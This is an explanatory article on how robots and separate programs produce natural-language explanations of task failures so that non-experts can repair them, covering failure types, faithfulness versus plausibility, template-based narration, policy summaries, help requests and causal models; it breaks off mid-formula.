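# Natural-language explanations of robot failures to guide human repair

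## What is a robot failure explanation, and what is it for?

A robot failure explanation is a statement in ordinary language of why a robot's task went wrong, such as "the robot dropped the pot on its way to the stove" or "the robot cannot find the milk because the cereal box hides it." The robot itself may produce the explanation, or a separate program may produce it from the robot's records. Its purpose is usually to help a person fix the problem.

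Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018), in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, report that robots in the field often run for only a few hours between failures, and that the cause of a symptom is often unclear even to trained roboticists. They define a failure as any departure from ideal, normal or correct functioning, including behaviour that only seems wrong to people. This broad definition covers cases where a robot does exactly what its designers programmed but still ruins something its owner cares about.

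The person nearest to a stopped robot is rarely an engineer. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) considers homeowners, medical laboratory technicians and warehouse workers, and calls them non-experts because they have no formal training in robotics or machine learning. An explanation must let these people understand the cause correctly and then supply a solution. Das and colleagues exclude complex hardware faults, which a homeowner may be unable to fix even with a good explanation. The repair is what the person does in response, which may be moving an object, changing the plan, giving the robot new demonstrations or correcting its objective.

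### What a robot records

*REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) uses a large language model to explain a robot's failures, and the data it stores are typical: colour images with a distance reading for each pixel, a sound recording, the state of the arm and gripper, a timestamped list of actions, and the plan the robot was following. Some arms also carry a wrist sensor that measures force and twist. These data overlap only in part, and a microphone will often pick up a falling object that the camera misses.

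Giving a person all of these records does little good. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) found that users located and explained failures no more accurately with a display of every sensor stream than with plain video. The study tested one mobile robot in one environment, but its result is a fair reason to put the records into words first.

### From objective to movement

Suppose a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee to a desk passes close to a laptop and spills coffee on it. Researchers who study learned objectives have used versions of this scene for years. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), a person wants the cup kept away from the laptop to avoid spills. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the cup is fragile and at risk of slipping.

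At the top of the task stands the objective, or reward function: the scoring of behaviour that the robot tries to maximise. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, write the score of a whole path $\tau$ as

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{s \in \tau} \theta^{\top}\phi(s)$$

where $s$ is the state of the scene at one moment, $\phi(s)$ is a list of measured features (the tilt of the cup, its distance from the laptop) and $\theta$ is a list of weights, one for each feature. A large weight on distance from the laptop makes wide detours worth their extra length.

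The level below the objective is the plan, a sequence of steps that should bring the robot to the goal: pick up the cup, carry it to the desk, set it down. Each step is a subgoal with an outcome that someone can check. After the first, the cup should be in the gripper. In *Being-0* (2025), a humanoid robot fetches coffee while a high-level model writes down which subtask has just ended and which should come next. Each subgoal breaks down into smaller actions. The simulated household robot that Das and colleagues used had seven, including detecting an object, finding a grasp, grasping and lifting. At the lowest level, a policy, the rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does, turns each action into joint motion.

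Some robots do not separate these stages. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements directly (*FailSafe*, 2025), so there may be no written plan to inspect afterwards. A robot may also have no explicit objective. A robot that learns by imitation copies what people did in similar situations, and Bobu and colleagues point out that such a policy does not capture why the behaviour was desirable.

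### One spill, four causes

The coffee on the laptop could have come from any of these stages.

| What went wrong | Kind of failure | What an explanation might say | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper slipped | Execution failure: a step of a sound plan did not come off | "The cup tipped because the grip was too weak." | Tighten the grip, or use a cup that is easier to hold |
| The camera missed the laptop | Execution failure, with its origin in perception | "The robot did not detect the laptop, because papers were covering it." | Clear the papers away or improve the light, then retry |
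| The plan left out a step | Planning failure: the steps would not achieve the goal even if each succeeded | "The plan had no step for putting the lid on the cup." | Add the step |
| The learned objective gave no weight to distance from laptops | Wrong objective: the robot pursued something other than what the person wants | "Distance from the laptop makes no difference to the route the robot chooses." | Give new demonstrations that keep clear of the laptop, or correct the objective |

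The case in the last row can arise without anyone being careless. In Merker and colleagues' version of the story, the person teaching the robot concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and her demonstrations pass the laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell from those demonstrations alone whether she didn't care about the laptop or had too much else to attend to.

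A bystander sees roughly the same thing in every row, an arm carrying a cup past a laptop and coffee landing on the keys. For two of the causes, the movements can be identical. If the robot never detected the laptop, it has no distance to compute, so the laptop's term drops out of the sum above. The term also drops out if the weight on that distance is zero. In both cases, the robot compares routes on the remaining features and, other things equal, picks the same one. However, a scene graph (a list of the objects present, their states and their spatial relations at one moment) would contain a laptop only in the second case.

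A slip is also hard to diagnose by watching, because its cause may not be visible. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated thousands of failures whose causes they had set. Objects slid out of the gripper because the grip was weak, the object was heavy or its surface was slippery. A classifier given force and gripper data named the right cause 99% of the time. Classifiers given camera images levelled off at about 55%, compared with roughly 35% for guessing. Pathak and Krishna note that part of this gap follows from the design, since the simulated images do not show grip force or friction. They did not test whether people watching would do better than the classifiers. But people at home are in much the same position as the camera-based classifiers. *Helping or watching it happen*, on how participants respond to a robot that fails during a turn-taking game,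 points out that end users must often infer causes from the robot's observable behaviour alone.

What a sensor reveals depends on the failure, and for some failures cameras reveal a lot. In *Which Hand Was Late?*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) simulated two arms opening a locked door, one turning a key while the other pushes. Images from three cameras were enough to distinguish, almost perfectly, a mistimed attempt from one in which the push was too weak.

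The same experiment gives some of the clearest evidence that the right repair depends on the cause. Bonin and colleagues replayed each failed attempt under each correction. When the only fault was that the hands acted at different times, correcting the timing opened the door in 127 of 133 attempts. In another 119 attempts, the push was also too weak. Correcting the timing alone opened the door in 3 of these, pushing harder alone in none, and doing both in 81. A misdiagnosis can also lead to the wrong repair, because the pushing hand's sensors give similar readings for a late key and a stiff lock, and a robot relying on them would push harder in both cases.

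The owner of the laptop faces the same risk. If the objective was at fault and she tightens the grip, the robot will carry the next cup past the laptop by the same route. If the grip was at fault, an afternoon of new demonstrations won't stop the next cup from slipping. Pathak and Krishna set the cost of a wrong repair at ten times that of a right one, since somebody has to carry it out, undo it and start again. They assumed this figure rather than measuring it, and it seems low, if anything, when a laptop could be damaged.

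### Detecting, locating, explaining, repairing

Research on robot failures separates detecting a failure from explaining it. Failure detection means deciding whether a failure has happened, and failure localization means finding the moment or step at which it happened. A failure explanation gives the cause, which is the basis for repair. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026) treats detection as classification, a choice between fixed answers, and reasoning about causes as open-ended writing.

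Failures can be hard to detect. In the coffee example, the cup may well reach the desk, so a check of the final subgoal ("is the cup on the desk?") would report success. The spill would be detected as a failure only if the goal included keeping the laptop dry.

Localizing a failure can be difficult because a robot may detect it some time after it happens. In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, a robot that has to boil water drops the pot 36 seconds into the task, on the way to the stove, and goes through the remaining motions with an empty gripper. The subgoal check fails only at 44 seconds, when the pot should be on the burner. An explanation that covered only the later moment ("the pot was not on the burner") would be correct but of little use. Planning failures are even harder to place in time, because often no single moment went wrong. In a variant of the same task, every step succeeds,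 but the robot has put the pot on one burner and lit another.

Liu and colleagues' system distinguishes execution failures from planning failures by checking the subgoals in order. If one failed, the system looks for an execution failure in the events leading up to it. If all succeeded but the task still failed, it looks for a mistake in the plan. Both checks assume that the stated goal is what the person wants, so detecting a wrong objective requires a different test.

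Robots with no human nearby need the same divisions. According to the review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), most VLA systems of the time could not detect a failure and simply stopped when one occurred. One exception, LoHoVLA, first regenerates the failed action, and if the same failure recurs, it rewrites the subtask that the action belongs to.

### Who reads the explanation

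Robot failure explanations were first written for engineers. Das and colleagues quote a typical example, "localization mismatch with odometry", which means that the robot's estimate of its position disagrees with the distance its motion sensors have measured. An engineer can start work from that diagnosis, but a homeowner can't. For homeowners, Das and colleagues wrote sentences such as "Robot could not find the object because the object is hidden from view", which points to something they can move.

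An explanation may also be written for another program. Liu and colleagues passed their explanations to a language model that wrote a corrective plan. For the mismatched burners, the plan was to switch one off and the other on. *FailSafe* pairs each failure with recovery movements that the robot can execute directly. Explanations for such programs must state the cause in a form that maps onto the actions available to the program, and they can leave out reassurance and lay vocabulary.

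Human readers also differ in how well they can act on the same message. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran a browser game in which people acted on a robot's written requests for help, such as a request to connect two of its parts. Both groups of players received the same requests, but only one group saw reference information, such as labels on the parts. Players with the information succeeded 76.2% of the time, and those without it 47.9%. The study's terms "expert" and "novice" refer only to what appeared on the screen, not to players' backgrounds, and the messages were requests for action, not explanations of a cause. The result still suggests that a reader who cannot recognise a LiDAR sensor may struggle to act on a sentence that names one.

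### Plausible, faithful, grounded, confabulated

An explanation can satisfy its reader and still be wrong, so researchers need several terms for a good explanation. The robot might explain the spill by saying, "The cup slipped in the gripper."

- The account is *plausible* if the owner of the laptop finds it convincing, whether or not the cup slipped.
- It is *faithful* if a slip is what actually caused the spill.
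- It is *grounded* if the robot's records support each claim in it, for instance with a sudden change in wrist force just before the coffee spilled.
- It is *confabulated* if the program invented the slip and nothing in the records supports it.

The contrast between plausibility and faithfulness comes from research on language-processing models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. For robots, the definition of faithfulness has to be slightly broader, because a faithful explanation may have to accurately describe either a physical event, such as a slip, or the process that chose the route, such as one that gave zero weight to distance from laptops.

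A grounded explanation is not necessarily faithful. The camera images may fully support "The arm passed very close to the laptop" without ruling out any of the four causes. Grounding does let a reader check the explanation against the records, and some recent systems make this easier. *KITE* (2026) condenses a long video of a robot at work into a few key frames with a sketch of the layout, and a vision-language model (which takes images and text and answers in text) reasons from those.

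Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who mistakes the interpretation accompanying a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend for the program's real reasoning. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, a view that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still adopts. For example, an account of the spill might be right that the cup slipped but wrong that the grip was weak, when the cup was actually wet.

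Their most awkward claim for robotics is that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, since anyone who already understood the system would not need the explanation. In a simulator, experimenters can compare the explanation with the fault they planted. Faults on a real desk are not planted, so, as Pathak and Krishna note, there is no known true cause against which to score a diagnosis.

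## How did robots describe their behaviour before language models?

Early programs that described a robot's behaviour built their sentences from material that programmers had prepared, such as a map with room names, a list of true-or-false facts about the scene, and a small grammar. Each phrase stood for a value stored in the robot's memory, so these programs had little scope to invent details, though they could still leave out a fact the reader needed.

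### Turning a route into a narrative

In *Verbalization* (2016), Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso introduced that term for narrating a robot's recorded experience. Their robot escorted visitors and carried objects between offices in three buildings joined by bridges. The narrations were meant for several kinds of reader. Developers examine logs in great detail, an office worker may want to know why the robot arrived late, and a person walking beside it may only want to know how far they have come.

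The robot's map is a set of points. Each has a position $(x, y)$, a building $b$ and a floor $z$, and some have a label such as a room number or "kitchen". A route is a start, a finish and a list of points between them, joined by straight edges with known lengths and travel times. The simplest narration describes the edges in order, with sentences like "I went straight for 8.5 meters and turned left", which are accurate but almost useless to an office worker.

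Rosenthal and colleagues therefore defined a *verbalization space*, a set of three independent settings that fix how the program tells a route.

| Setting | What it controls | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | The vocabulary | Level 1: raw coordinates. Level 2: angles, distances and times. Level 3: left and right turns and straight stretches. Level 4: rooms, corridors and other landmarks |
| Locality | The part of the route | The whole route, one building or floor, or the surroundings of one landmark |
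| Specificity | The amount of detail | General picture: start, finish, total distance or time. Summary: the same for each floor. Detailed narrative: every edge |

One of their routes runs from office 3201 on the third floor to office 7416 on the seventh. If a researcher asks for Level 4, the whole route and a detailed narrative, the program selects the landmark vocabulary, labels every point on the route with its location, and keeps all the points because the request covers the whole route. It then merges neighbouring points that share a label, which leaves seven segments: the first office, the 3200 corridor, the elevator, the bridge, the kitchen, the 7400 corridor and the second office. For each segment it fills in a hand-written template, such as "I went through the [corridor]", and picks the verb at random from a few synonyms to avoid repetition. Finally, it joins the pieces with "then"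 to produce a narrative that begins "I started from office 3201, then I went through the 3200 corridor" and continues in the same way to office 7416.

A visitor who walked along might want to know how far they went on the seventh floor. The settings are Level 2, the region "seventh floor" and the general picture. The program attaches distances and times to the edges, discards everything on the third floor, and treats what remains as a single segment. It then needs only one template to produce "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

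Rosenthal and colleagues checked the program by running it on 24 randomly generated routes at every combination of settings and counting the words. Detailed narratives averaged between 55 and 104 words, summaries between 14 and 21, and general pictures between 10 and 18. Summaries were hardly longer than general pictures because half of the routes stayed on one floor, where the two settings produce the same text. The settings therefore change the text as intended, but the check involved no readers, so it gives no evidence about whether anyone understood the robot better.

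Either narrative could be accurate and still tell the office worker little about why the robot was late. The algorithm translates the planned route into English, and Rosenthal and colleagues chose not to distinguish between a route the robot is about to drive and one it has already driven. If a trolley had blocked the 7400 corridor for five minutes, the landmark narrative would read the same. A Level 2 narrative that used actual travel times would include an unusually large number of seconds, but the worker would have to notice it and guess that a trolley was the cause.

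Other groups applied narration to tasks other than navigating corridors. Zhu, Perera and colleagues, in *Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience*, built a verbalization system for a humanoid robot working in a kitchen. Canal and colleagues extended the verbalization space to task plans in general, provided that someone first tags each action and predicate with its meaning. Moulin-Frier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *DAC-h3*, gave the child-sized humanoid iCub an autobiographical memory that let it tell a story of its own experience. Their study with people unfamiliar with the robot tested how much initiative it should take in an interaction, not the stories it told.

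### Answering questions about a policy

A narrative covers one run, but someone who has watched a robot do something odd may want the general rule behind it, which is often hard to find even in the program code. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, point out that when engineers encode a policy with statistical methods, a co-worker may learn nothing useful about the robot's behaviour from reading the code. Their system learns a description of the policy by observing it and answers questions from that description.

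The programmer first specifies the actions worth describing and a set of predicates, which are true-or-false tests on the robot's state, each paired with an English phrase. While the robot works, the system builds a model of its behaviour by recording which states it passes through and what it does in each. A person's question must take one of a few forms: when the robot does something, why it did not do something, or what it does under some condition. The form determines which states in the model are relevant. The system then uses a procedure from circuit design to find the shortest logical formula that covers those states, and expresses the formula using the English phrases.

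The coffee-carrying arm gives a small example with three predicates: the path is clear ($P$), a laptop is beside the route ($L$), and the lid is on the cup ($C$). Suppose the system has watched two robots. Both wait whenever the path is blocked, which covers four of the eight combinations. In the other four, they behave as follows.

| Path clear | Laptop beside route | Lid on | Robot A | Robot B |
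|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | straight route | straight route |
| yes | no | yes | straight route | straight route |
| yes | yes | no | detour | straight route |
| yes | yes | yes | straight route | straight route |

The owner asks Robot A, "When do you take the straight route?" Three rows match. Reading them out would give three conditions of three facts each, so the system looks for pairs of rows that differ in a single fact and drops that fact. The rows without a laptop differ only in the lid, so they merge into "the path is clear and there is no laptop". The rows with the lid on differ only in the laptop, and they merge into "the path is clear and the lid is on". No further merging is possible. In symbols, the answer is

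$$(P \wedge \neg L) \vee (P \wedge C)$$

and in English, "I take the straight route when the path is clear and there is no laptop beside it, or when the path is clear and the lid is on."

For Robot B, all four rows match. They merge in pairs, and the pairs merge again, leaving only $P$, which gives the explanation "I take the straight route when the path is clear." The explanation doesn't mention the laptop because the laptop makes no difference to what Robot B does. An owner who expected to hear about laptops has therefore found the fault in the objective that would have taken her the most effort to find by watching the robot.

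A contrastive explanation compares what happened with a nearby case that would have turned out as the person wanted. Suppose Robot A takes the long way round while carrying an open cup because there is a laptop beside the straight route, and its owner asks, "Why didn't you take the straight route?" The system looks for the states closest to the actual one in which Robot A does go straight. It finds two, one without the laptop and one with the lid on the cup, and each differs from the actual state in a single fact. The robot can therefore answer, "Because there is a laptop beside the route and the lid is off," which gives the owner two ways to change the outcome.

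The same question also reveals faults in perception. Suppose Robot A fails to detect the laptop and spills coffee on it. The predicates depend on what the robot perceives, so the system classifies the state as "no laptop". If asked why it did not take the detour, the robot would answer that there was no laptop beside the route. The owner can see the laptop and so knows that the camera or the detector is at fault. Robot B would not have mentioned the laptop.

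The quality of these answers depends on the predicates and the observations. If nobody wrote a predicate for laptops, the system describes Robots A and B identically when the lid is on or the table is empty, and it cannot describe how they differ when the lid is off beside a laptop. Unobserved states cause a subtler problem. Suppose the system has never seen Robot A carry an open cup past a laptop. The usual compression procedure, the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, lets its user mark a missing case as "don't care", and then treats that case in whichever way makes the formula shorter. Here the shorter formula is $P$, so Robot A would receive Robot B's description, which makes an unqualified claim about a situation Robot A has never been in. Marking the missing case as "no" would make the opposite mistake of claiming that Robot A takes a detour, which is also untested. The problem grows quickly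 with the number of predicates. Three predicates give eight combinations and twenty give more than a million, of which any real set of runs will cover a tiny fraction.

Hayes and Shah demonstrated the system on hand-coded rules, on a policy stored as a table of learned values, and on a policy learned by a deep neural network. The method can handle all three because it needs only the states and actions, not access to the network's internals. They also say the system helps non-experts diagnose faults. The worked example makes this plausible, at least for people who know which conditions ought to appear in the description, but Robot B's description does not help an owner who has not thought about laptops.

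### Choosing the words a helper will act on

A person who has to fix a failure may not care which rule the robot followed or which route it took. In *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, Tellex, Knepper and colleagues (2014) studied what a robot should say when it needs someone to do something now. Knepper, Tellex and colleagues published the journal version, *Recovering from Failure by Asking for Help*, in 2015.

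The robots were small wheeled machines with arms that assembled an IKEA table by following a 48-step symbolic plan. Without failures the job took about ten minutes, but in the experiments something went wrong roughly every two minutes. Cameras in the room tracked the position of every robot, person and furniture part. From these positions the system computed a list of predicates, such as whether a robot was holding a given leg, and compared it with what the plan required before and after each step. If a robot was not holding a leg after trying to pick it up, the system registered a failure. It then used a model written by the programmers to find an action a person could take to make the missing condition true. The resulting request was still in symbolic form.

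The simplest way for a robot to ask for help is to say "Help me" every time. The next simplest is to use a template, such as "Hand me part 2", but the person doesn't know which leg is part 2. Ekpo and colleagues' players faced a similar problem in 2026, when they had to act on robots' requests without labels for the parts. Instead of using a template, Tellex and colleagues generated many candidate sentences from a small grammar of verbs, objects and prepositions, and scored each one.

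The scoring used the Generalized Grounding Graph, a model developed in earlier work to let robots *follow* instructions. Given a sentence $\Lambda$ and a model of the room $M$, it considers ways $\Gamma$ of attaching the sentence's phrases to things in the room. For example, "the white leg" attaches to a particular leg, and the whole sentence attaches to an action $\gamma_a$. For each way, it estimates the probability that every phrase fits the thing it is attached to, written $p(\Phi \mid \Lambda, \Gamma, M)$, as a product of one factor per phrase. The method is called inverse semantics because it runs the model in reverse, starting from the action the robot wants, $\gamma_a^*$, and searching for words.

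The first scoring rule picks the sentence that best fits the wanted action:

$$h_1(\Lambda) = \max_{\Gamma:\ \gamma_a = \gamma_a^*} p(\Phi \mid \Lambda, \Gamma, M)$$

It is flawed because adding a phrase can never raise a sentence's score. Each phrase multiplies the score by a number no greater than 1. "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" can therefore never score higher than "Give me the white leg", even when the room has many white legs.

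The second rule asks how likely a listener is to arrive at the right action. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an interpretation given that the words fit is proportional to $p(\Phi \mid \Lambda, \Gamma, M)$ times the probability of that interpretation before anyone checks the fit. Tellex and colleagues assumed that this second factor is the same for all interpretations, so it cancels, leaving

$$h_2(\Lambda) = \frac{\sum_{\Gamma:\ \gamma_a = \gamma_a^*} p(\Phi \mid \Lambda, \Gamma, M)}{\sum_{\Gamma'} p(\Phi \mid \Lambda, \Gamma', M)}$$

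The numerator adds up the interpretations that lead to the right action, and the denominator adds up all of them. Computing the denominator requires working out every way the sentence could be interpreted.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. The robot needs the white leg on the black table, but there is another white leg on the floor. A phrase fits an object with probability 0.9 if it describes the object correctly and 0.1 if it describes it wrongly.

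| Request | Fit to the leg on the table | Fit to the leg on the floor | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Give me the white leg" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 / 1.8 = 0.50 |
| "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.81 / 0.90 = 0.90 |

The first rule chooses the ambiguous request, while the second chooses the clear one. If there were only one white leg, both requests would score 1 under the second rule, because there would be nothing to confuse it with. Computing every interpretation takes a lot of computing time, so in practice the program applies the second rule only to the few requests that score best under the first.

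Cancelling the factor simplifies how people interpret a robot's request. A person who has just watched the robot fumble for the leg on the table will guess which leg it wants, whatever the wording. In the model, that leg starts out no more likely than any other.

### What the user tests found

Tellex and colleagues ran two tests. In the online test, workers saw a picture of a scene with a robot's request and chose which of five short videos showed the right response. The model had learned word meanings from 326 requests that other online workers had written for filmed assembly steps. The researchers measured the share of correct choices.

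| Type of request | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.0% |
| "Help me" | 21.0% |
| Template ("Hand me part 2") | 47.0% |
| First scoring rule | 52.3% |
| Second scoring rule | 64.3% |
| Written by a person | 94.0% |

The difference between the template and the first rule could have been due to chance, but the second rule was a clear improvement ($p = 0.002$). The last row shows that there was still much room for improvement. Most mistakes came from ambiguous wording that the second rule did not remove. For example, many workers confused the leg "near" the black table with the leg "under" it. The templates were also weaker than they needed to be. *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* acknowledges that a programmer could write in proper names for the parts, but argues that this becomes impractical as the number of situations grows.

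The second test was in person with real robots. Sixteen people each spent fifteen minutes working on an assembly task of their own and helping the robots when asked. The robots said only "Please help me" to half of them, and worded their requests to the other half using the second scoring rule. If a problem remained after 60 seconds, the robots moved on to another part of the assembly.

| Measure | "Please help me" | Second scoring rule | $p$ |
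|---|---|---|---|
| Help given without a mistake | 57.1% | 77.6% | 0.039 |
| Problem solved within 60 seconds | 70.3% | 80% | 0.174 |
| Time to help, leaving out hand-overs | 33.3 s | 25.1 s | 0.092 |

Only the first difference passes the usual threshold of 0.05. Tellex and colleagues suggest that the success rates were close because a person with a vague request could try one thing after another until the minute was up. People who heard the specific requests also rated the robots as much better at communicating what they needed ($p = 0.001$). With eight people in each group, the results are encouraging but not conclusive. "Please help me" is also a weak baseline because it contains no information about what the robot needs. The study did not try the templates with real robots, so it cannot show that the listener model was worth the extra effort over a well-labelled set of stock phrases.

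One participant in the "Please help me" group complained about robots "not being able to communicate the actual problem they have." The specific requests, such as "Give me the white leg that is on the black table," also left out the cause and gave only the repair. Omitting the cause is often the right choice, because a person in the middle of another job wants to know what to pick up. It becomes a problem when the diagnosis is wrong or the cause persists. If the leg slipped because it was greasy, for example, it will slip again after the person hands it back.

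Within four hours of trials, the experimenters also had to step in 34 times, 19 times because the hardware was at risk and 15 times because old software had entered an infinite loop, and they restarted crashed software another five times. The conditions in a plan for assembling a table do not include a jammed gripper or an infinite loop, so the robots could not ask for help with them. Tellex and colleagues proposed that a robot should learn to direct some requests to a technician, but someone would still have to anticipate which kinds of problems need one.

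### What someone had to write first

Most of the work in these systems was preparation. The office robot needed a labelled map and a template for each type of place. The furniture robots needed a plan with explicit conditions, a model of what a person could do about each unmet condition, a grammar, and a room fitted with motion-capture cameras. Hayes and Shah's method does not need a plan, but it still requires predicates with English phrases attached. Moving any of these systems to a new kitchen means redoing much of this work, and they cannot describe a failure that nobody anticipated.

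Learning the descriptions from examples avoids the preparation. In *Summarizing a virtual robot's past actions in natural language*, DeChant and Bauer (2022) started with an existing dataset, made for teaching simulated robots to follow instructions, that paired actions with descriptions. They reversed the pairs to train a summarizer that produces descriptions from actions. One version used text that an automatic planner produces for the robot's actions, so it still needed a planner. Another used video frames from the robot's own viewpoint, which require only a camera.

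A year later, *Learning to Summarize and Answer Questions about a Virtual Robot's Past Actions* (DeChant, Akinola and Bauer, 2023) described a single system, built around a large language model, that was trained to do both jobs from video frames. The automatically generated training questions covered objects, actions and the order of events. Learning about objects by answering questions improved the system's summaries, even though it had received no summary training on those objects. Both studies used virtual robots and focused on what the robot had done, so neither shows whether a learned summarizer can identify why a task failed.

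*Learning to Forget* (Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues, 2026) classes such trained networks separately from systems that store a robot's past as text and describe it with templates or, more recently, with a language model that can search through hours of history. The office robot's program mentioned the kitchen only when a point on the route was labelled "kitchen". A trained network is more flexible, but its words have no such link to the record, so it can mention a kitchen the robot never passed.

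## How can a robot compute the cause of a failure from a model of its task?

Some systems first use a model of how the task succeeds and fails to work out the cause of a failure, then write a sentence explaining it, whereas a trained summarizer generates its text directly from video. Like the template-based programs, these model-based systems can mention only what their designers provided for.

*Why did I fail?* (Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, 2022) applies this approach to execution failures. A robot tries to stack one 5 cm cube on another, and when the cube falls off, the robot should give a reason such as "The upper cube was stacked too high."

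### Learning which conditions matter

The designer begins by listing variables that might affect the outcome. For the cubes, these were the upper cube's offset from the lower one in two directions, the height of release and the colour of each cube. A simulator then ran 20,000 drops with randomly chosen colours, offsets of up to 3 cm and heights from 0.4 to 10 cm. It recorded only the outcome, which was whether the upper cube stayed on top, so nobody had to label the cause of any failure.

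Choosing the conditions at random makes it possible to identify causes. A robot in a home might release cubes from too high mainly when its arm is also badly aligned, so its records would link height with failure even if height made no difference. In the random trials, nothing else changes systematically with height, so height must account for any difference in success.

The program divides each offset into five intervals and the height into seven, then uses statistical tests to identify which variables the outcome depends on. The result is a causal Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each effect given its causes. For the cubes, arrows ran to the outcome from both offsets and the height, but not from the colours. The outcome's table therefore had 5 × 5 × 7 = 175 cells, each based on an average of 114 simulated drops.

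The tests do not always yield a complete diagram. In a second task, dropping a ball into bowls, plates and glasses, the tests identified four links but not their directions, so Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro set the directions by hand. Their method assumes that the final diagram is correct.

### Searching outward from a failed drop

When a cube falls, the program looks up the conditions of the drop in the table. It then searches for the closest conditions $s'$ under which a drop would probably have worked:

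$$P(\text{on top} \mid s') > 0.8$$

The search is breadth-first, so it tries each change to the failed drop on its own before trying combinations. It stops at the first set of conditions that passes the threshold.

In one of Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's examples, the robot released the cube from 5 cm, offset by 1.5 cm in the $x$ direction and 0 cm in the $y$ direction. The table below shows the search, assuming that each step moves one variable to a neighbouring interval. The probabilities 0.58 and 0.91 come from the paper, and the others are invented.

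| Change to the failed drop | $x$ offset (cm) | $y$ offset (cm) | Height (cm) | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 to 1.8 | −0.6 to 0.6 | 4.5 to 5.9 | 0.58 |
| Release from lower | 0.6 to 1.8 | −0.6 to 0.6 | 3.2 to 4.5 | 0.91 |
| Release from higher | 0.6 to 1.8 | −0.6 to 0.6 | 5.9 to 7.3 | 0.45 |
| Centre the cube in $x$ | −0.6 to 0.6 | −0.6 to 0.6 | 4.5 to 5.9 | 0.95 |
| Move it further out in $x$ | 1.8 to 3 | −0.6 to 0.6 | 4.5 to 5.9 | 0.05 |
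| Move it off centre in $y$ | 0.6 to 1.8 | 0.6 to 1.8 | 4.5 to 5.9 | 0.35 |

Two changes pass the threshold, as they did in the real example. The program reports whichever it checks first, which depends on the order of the variables. Here it checked the lower release first and turned the difference between the two heights into the explanation "The upper cube was stacked too high." With the variables in another order, it would have given the offset as the cause, and that explanation would have been just as correct.

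Some failures need more than one change to fix. A cube released from 8 cm with a 2 cm offset had no predicted chance of staying on, and the nearest conditions with a good predicted chance had both a lower release and a smaller offset. The explanation was that the cube "was stacked too high and too far to the front". Each changed variable adds one phrase to the explanation, so the wording is simple to produce, and Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro left using a language model for this step to future work.

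The search looks for the repair with the fewest changes, which may not be the easiest one for a person. In one ball-dropping failure, the program suggested moving the gripper instead of fetching a larger bowl because that took fewer changes. Moving the gripper was probably also easier, but the method has no information about how much effort a repair takes.

### How well the model matches real robots

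The simulated cubes fell with no robot present, so Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro tested the model's predictions on two real robots. Each robot made 180 drops, five at each of 36 combinations of offset and height. For each combination, they compared the robot's success rate with the model's prediction, using a score based on the normalised difference between the two, which they call sim-to-real accuracy. It was 71% for one robot and 69% for the other, or 70% overall, and 72% for the ball task.

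These percentages measure how closely predicted success rates match real ones. If the score is one minus the average gap, 70% means that predictions were off by about 30 percentage points on average. *Why did I fail?* did not test whether the explanations were correct or whether anyone found them useful.

The simulation and the real robots differed most at the greater release heights. Success on the real robots began to fall at about 2 or 3.5 cm, lower than in the simulation. In the worked example, the remedy computed from the model was to release the cube from between 3.2 and 4.5 cm, which may still be too high for a real robot. The explanation would then identify the right variable but suggest too small a correction.

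A more direct test is to make the suggested change and run the task again. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) does this in simulation and judges each suggestion by whether it avoids the failure and how much it differs from the original case.

### Why did this particular cube fall?

A predicted success of 0.58 means that most simulated drops under those conditions worked. The explanation "stacked too high" therefore means that lower drops work more often, but the person picking up the cube wants to know why this one fell.

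The example shows how the two can differ. Of 100 drops from the original height, 42 fail, compared with 9 of 100 from the lower height. Suppose 9 in every 100 cubes are warped and would fall from any height. Then 9 of the 42 failures, about one in five, would have happened at the lower height too. For those cubes the explanation is false, even though every probability in the table is right.

*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) uses Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder of causation" to review explanation methods. The ladder's three levels are seeing a pattern, predicting the effect of an action, and imagining what would have happened if something had been different. The review places Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's method on the second level. That fits the cube example, because the table predicts how lower drops generally turn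 out, and the only evidence it uses from the failed drop is its offsets and height.

*WhatIf* (2026) uses the failed attempt itself to estimate physical properties such as mass and friction, and then compares other actions under those estimates. It calculates a quantity called regret:

$$\mathcal{R} = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[A(a^{\text{cf}};\, a^{F}, \xi)\right] \ge 0$$

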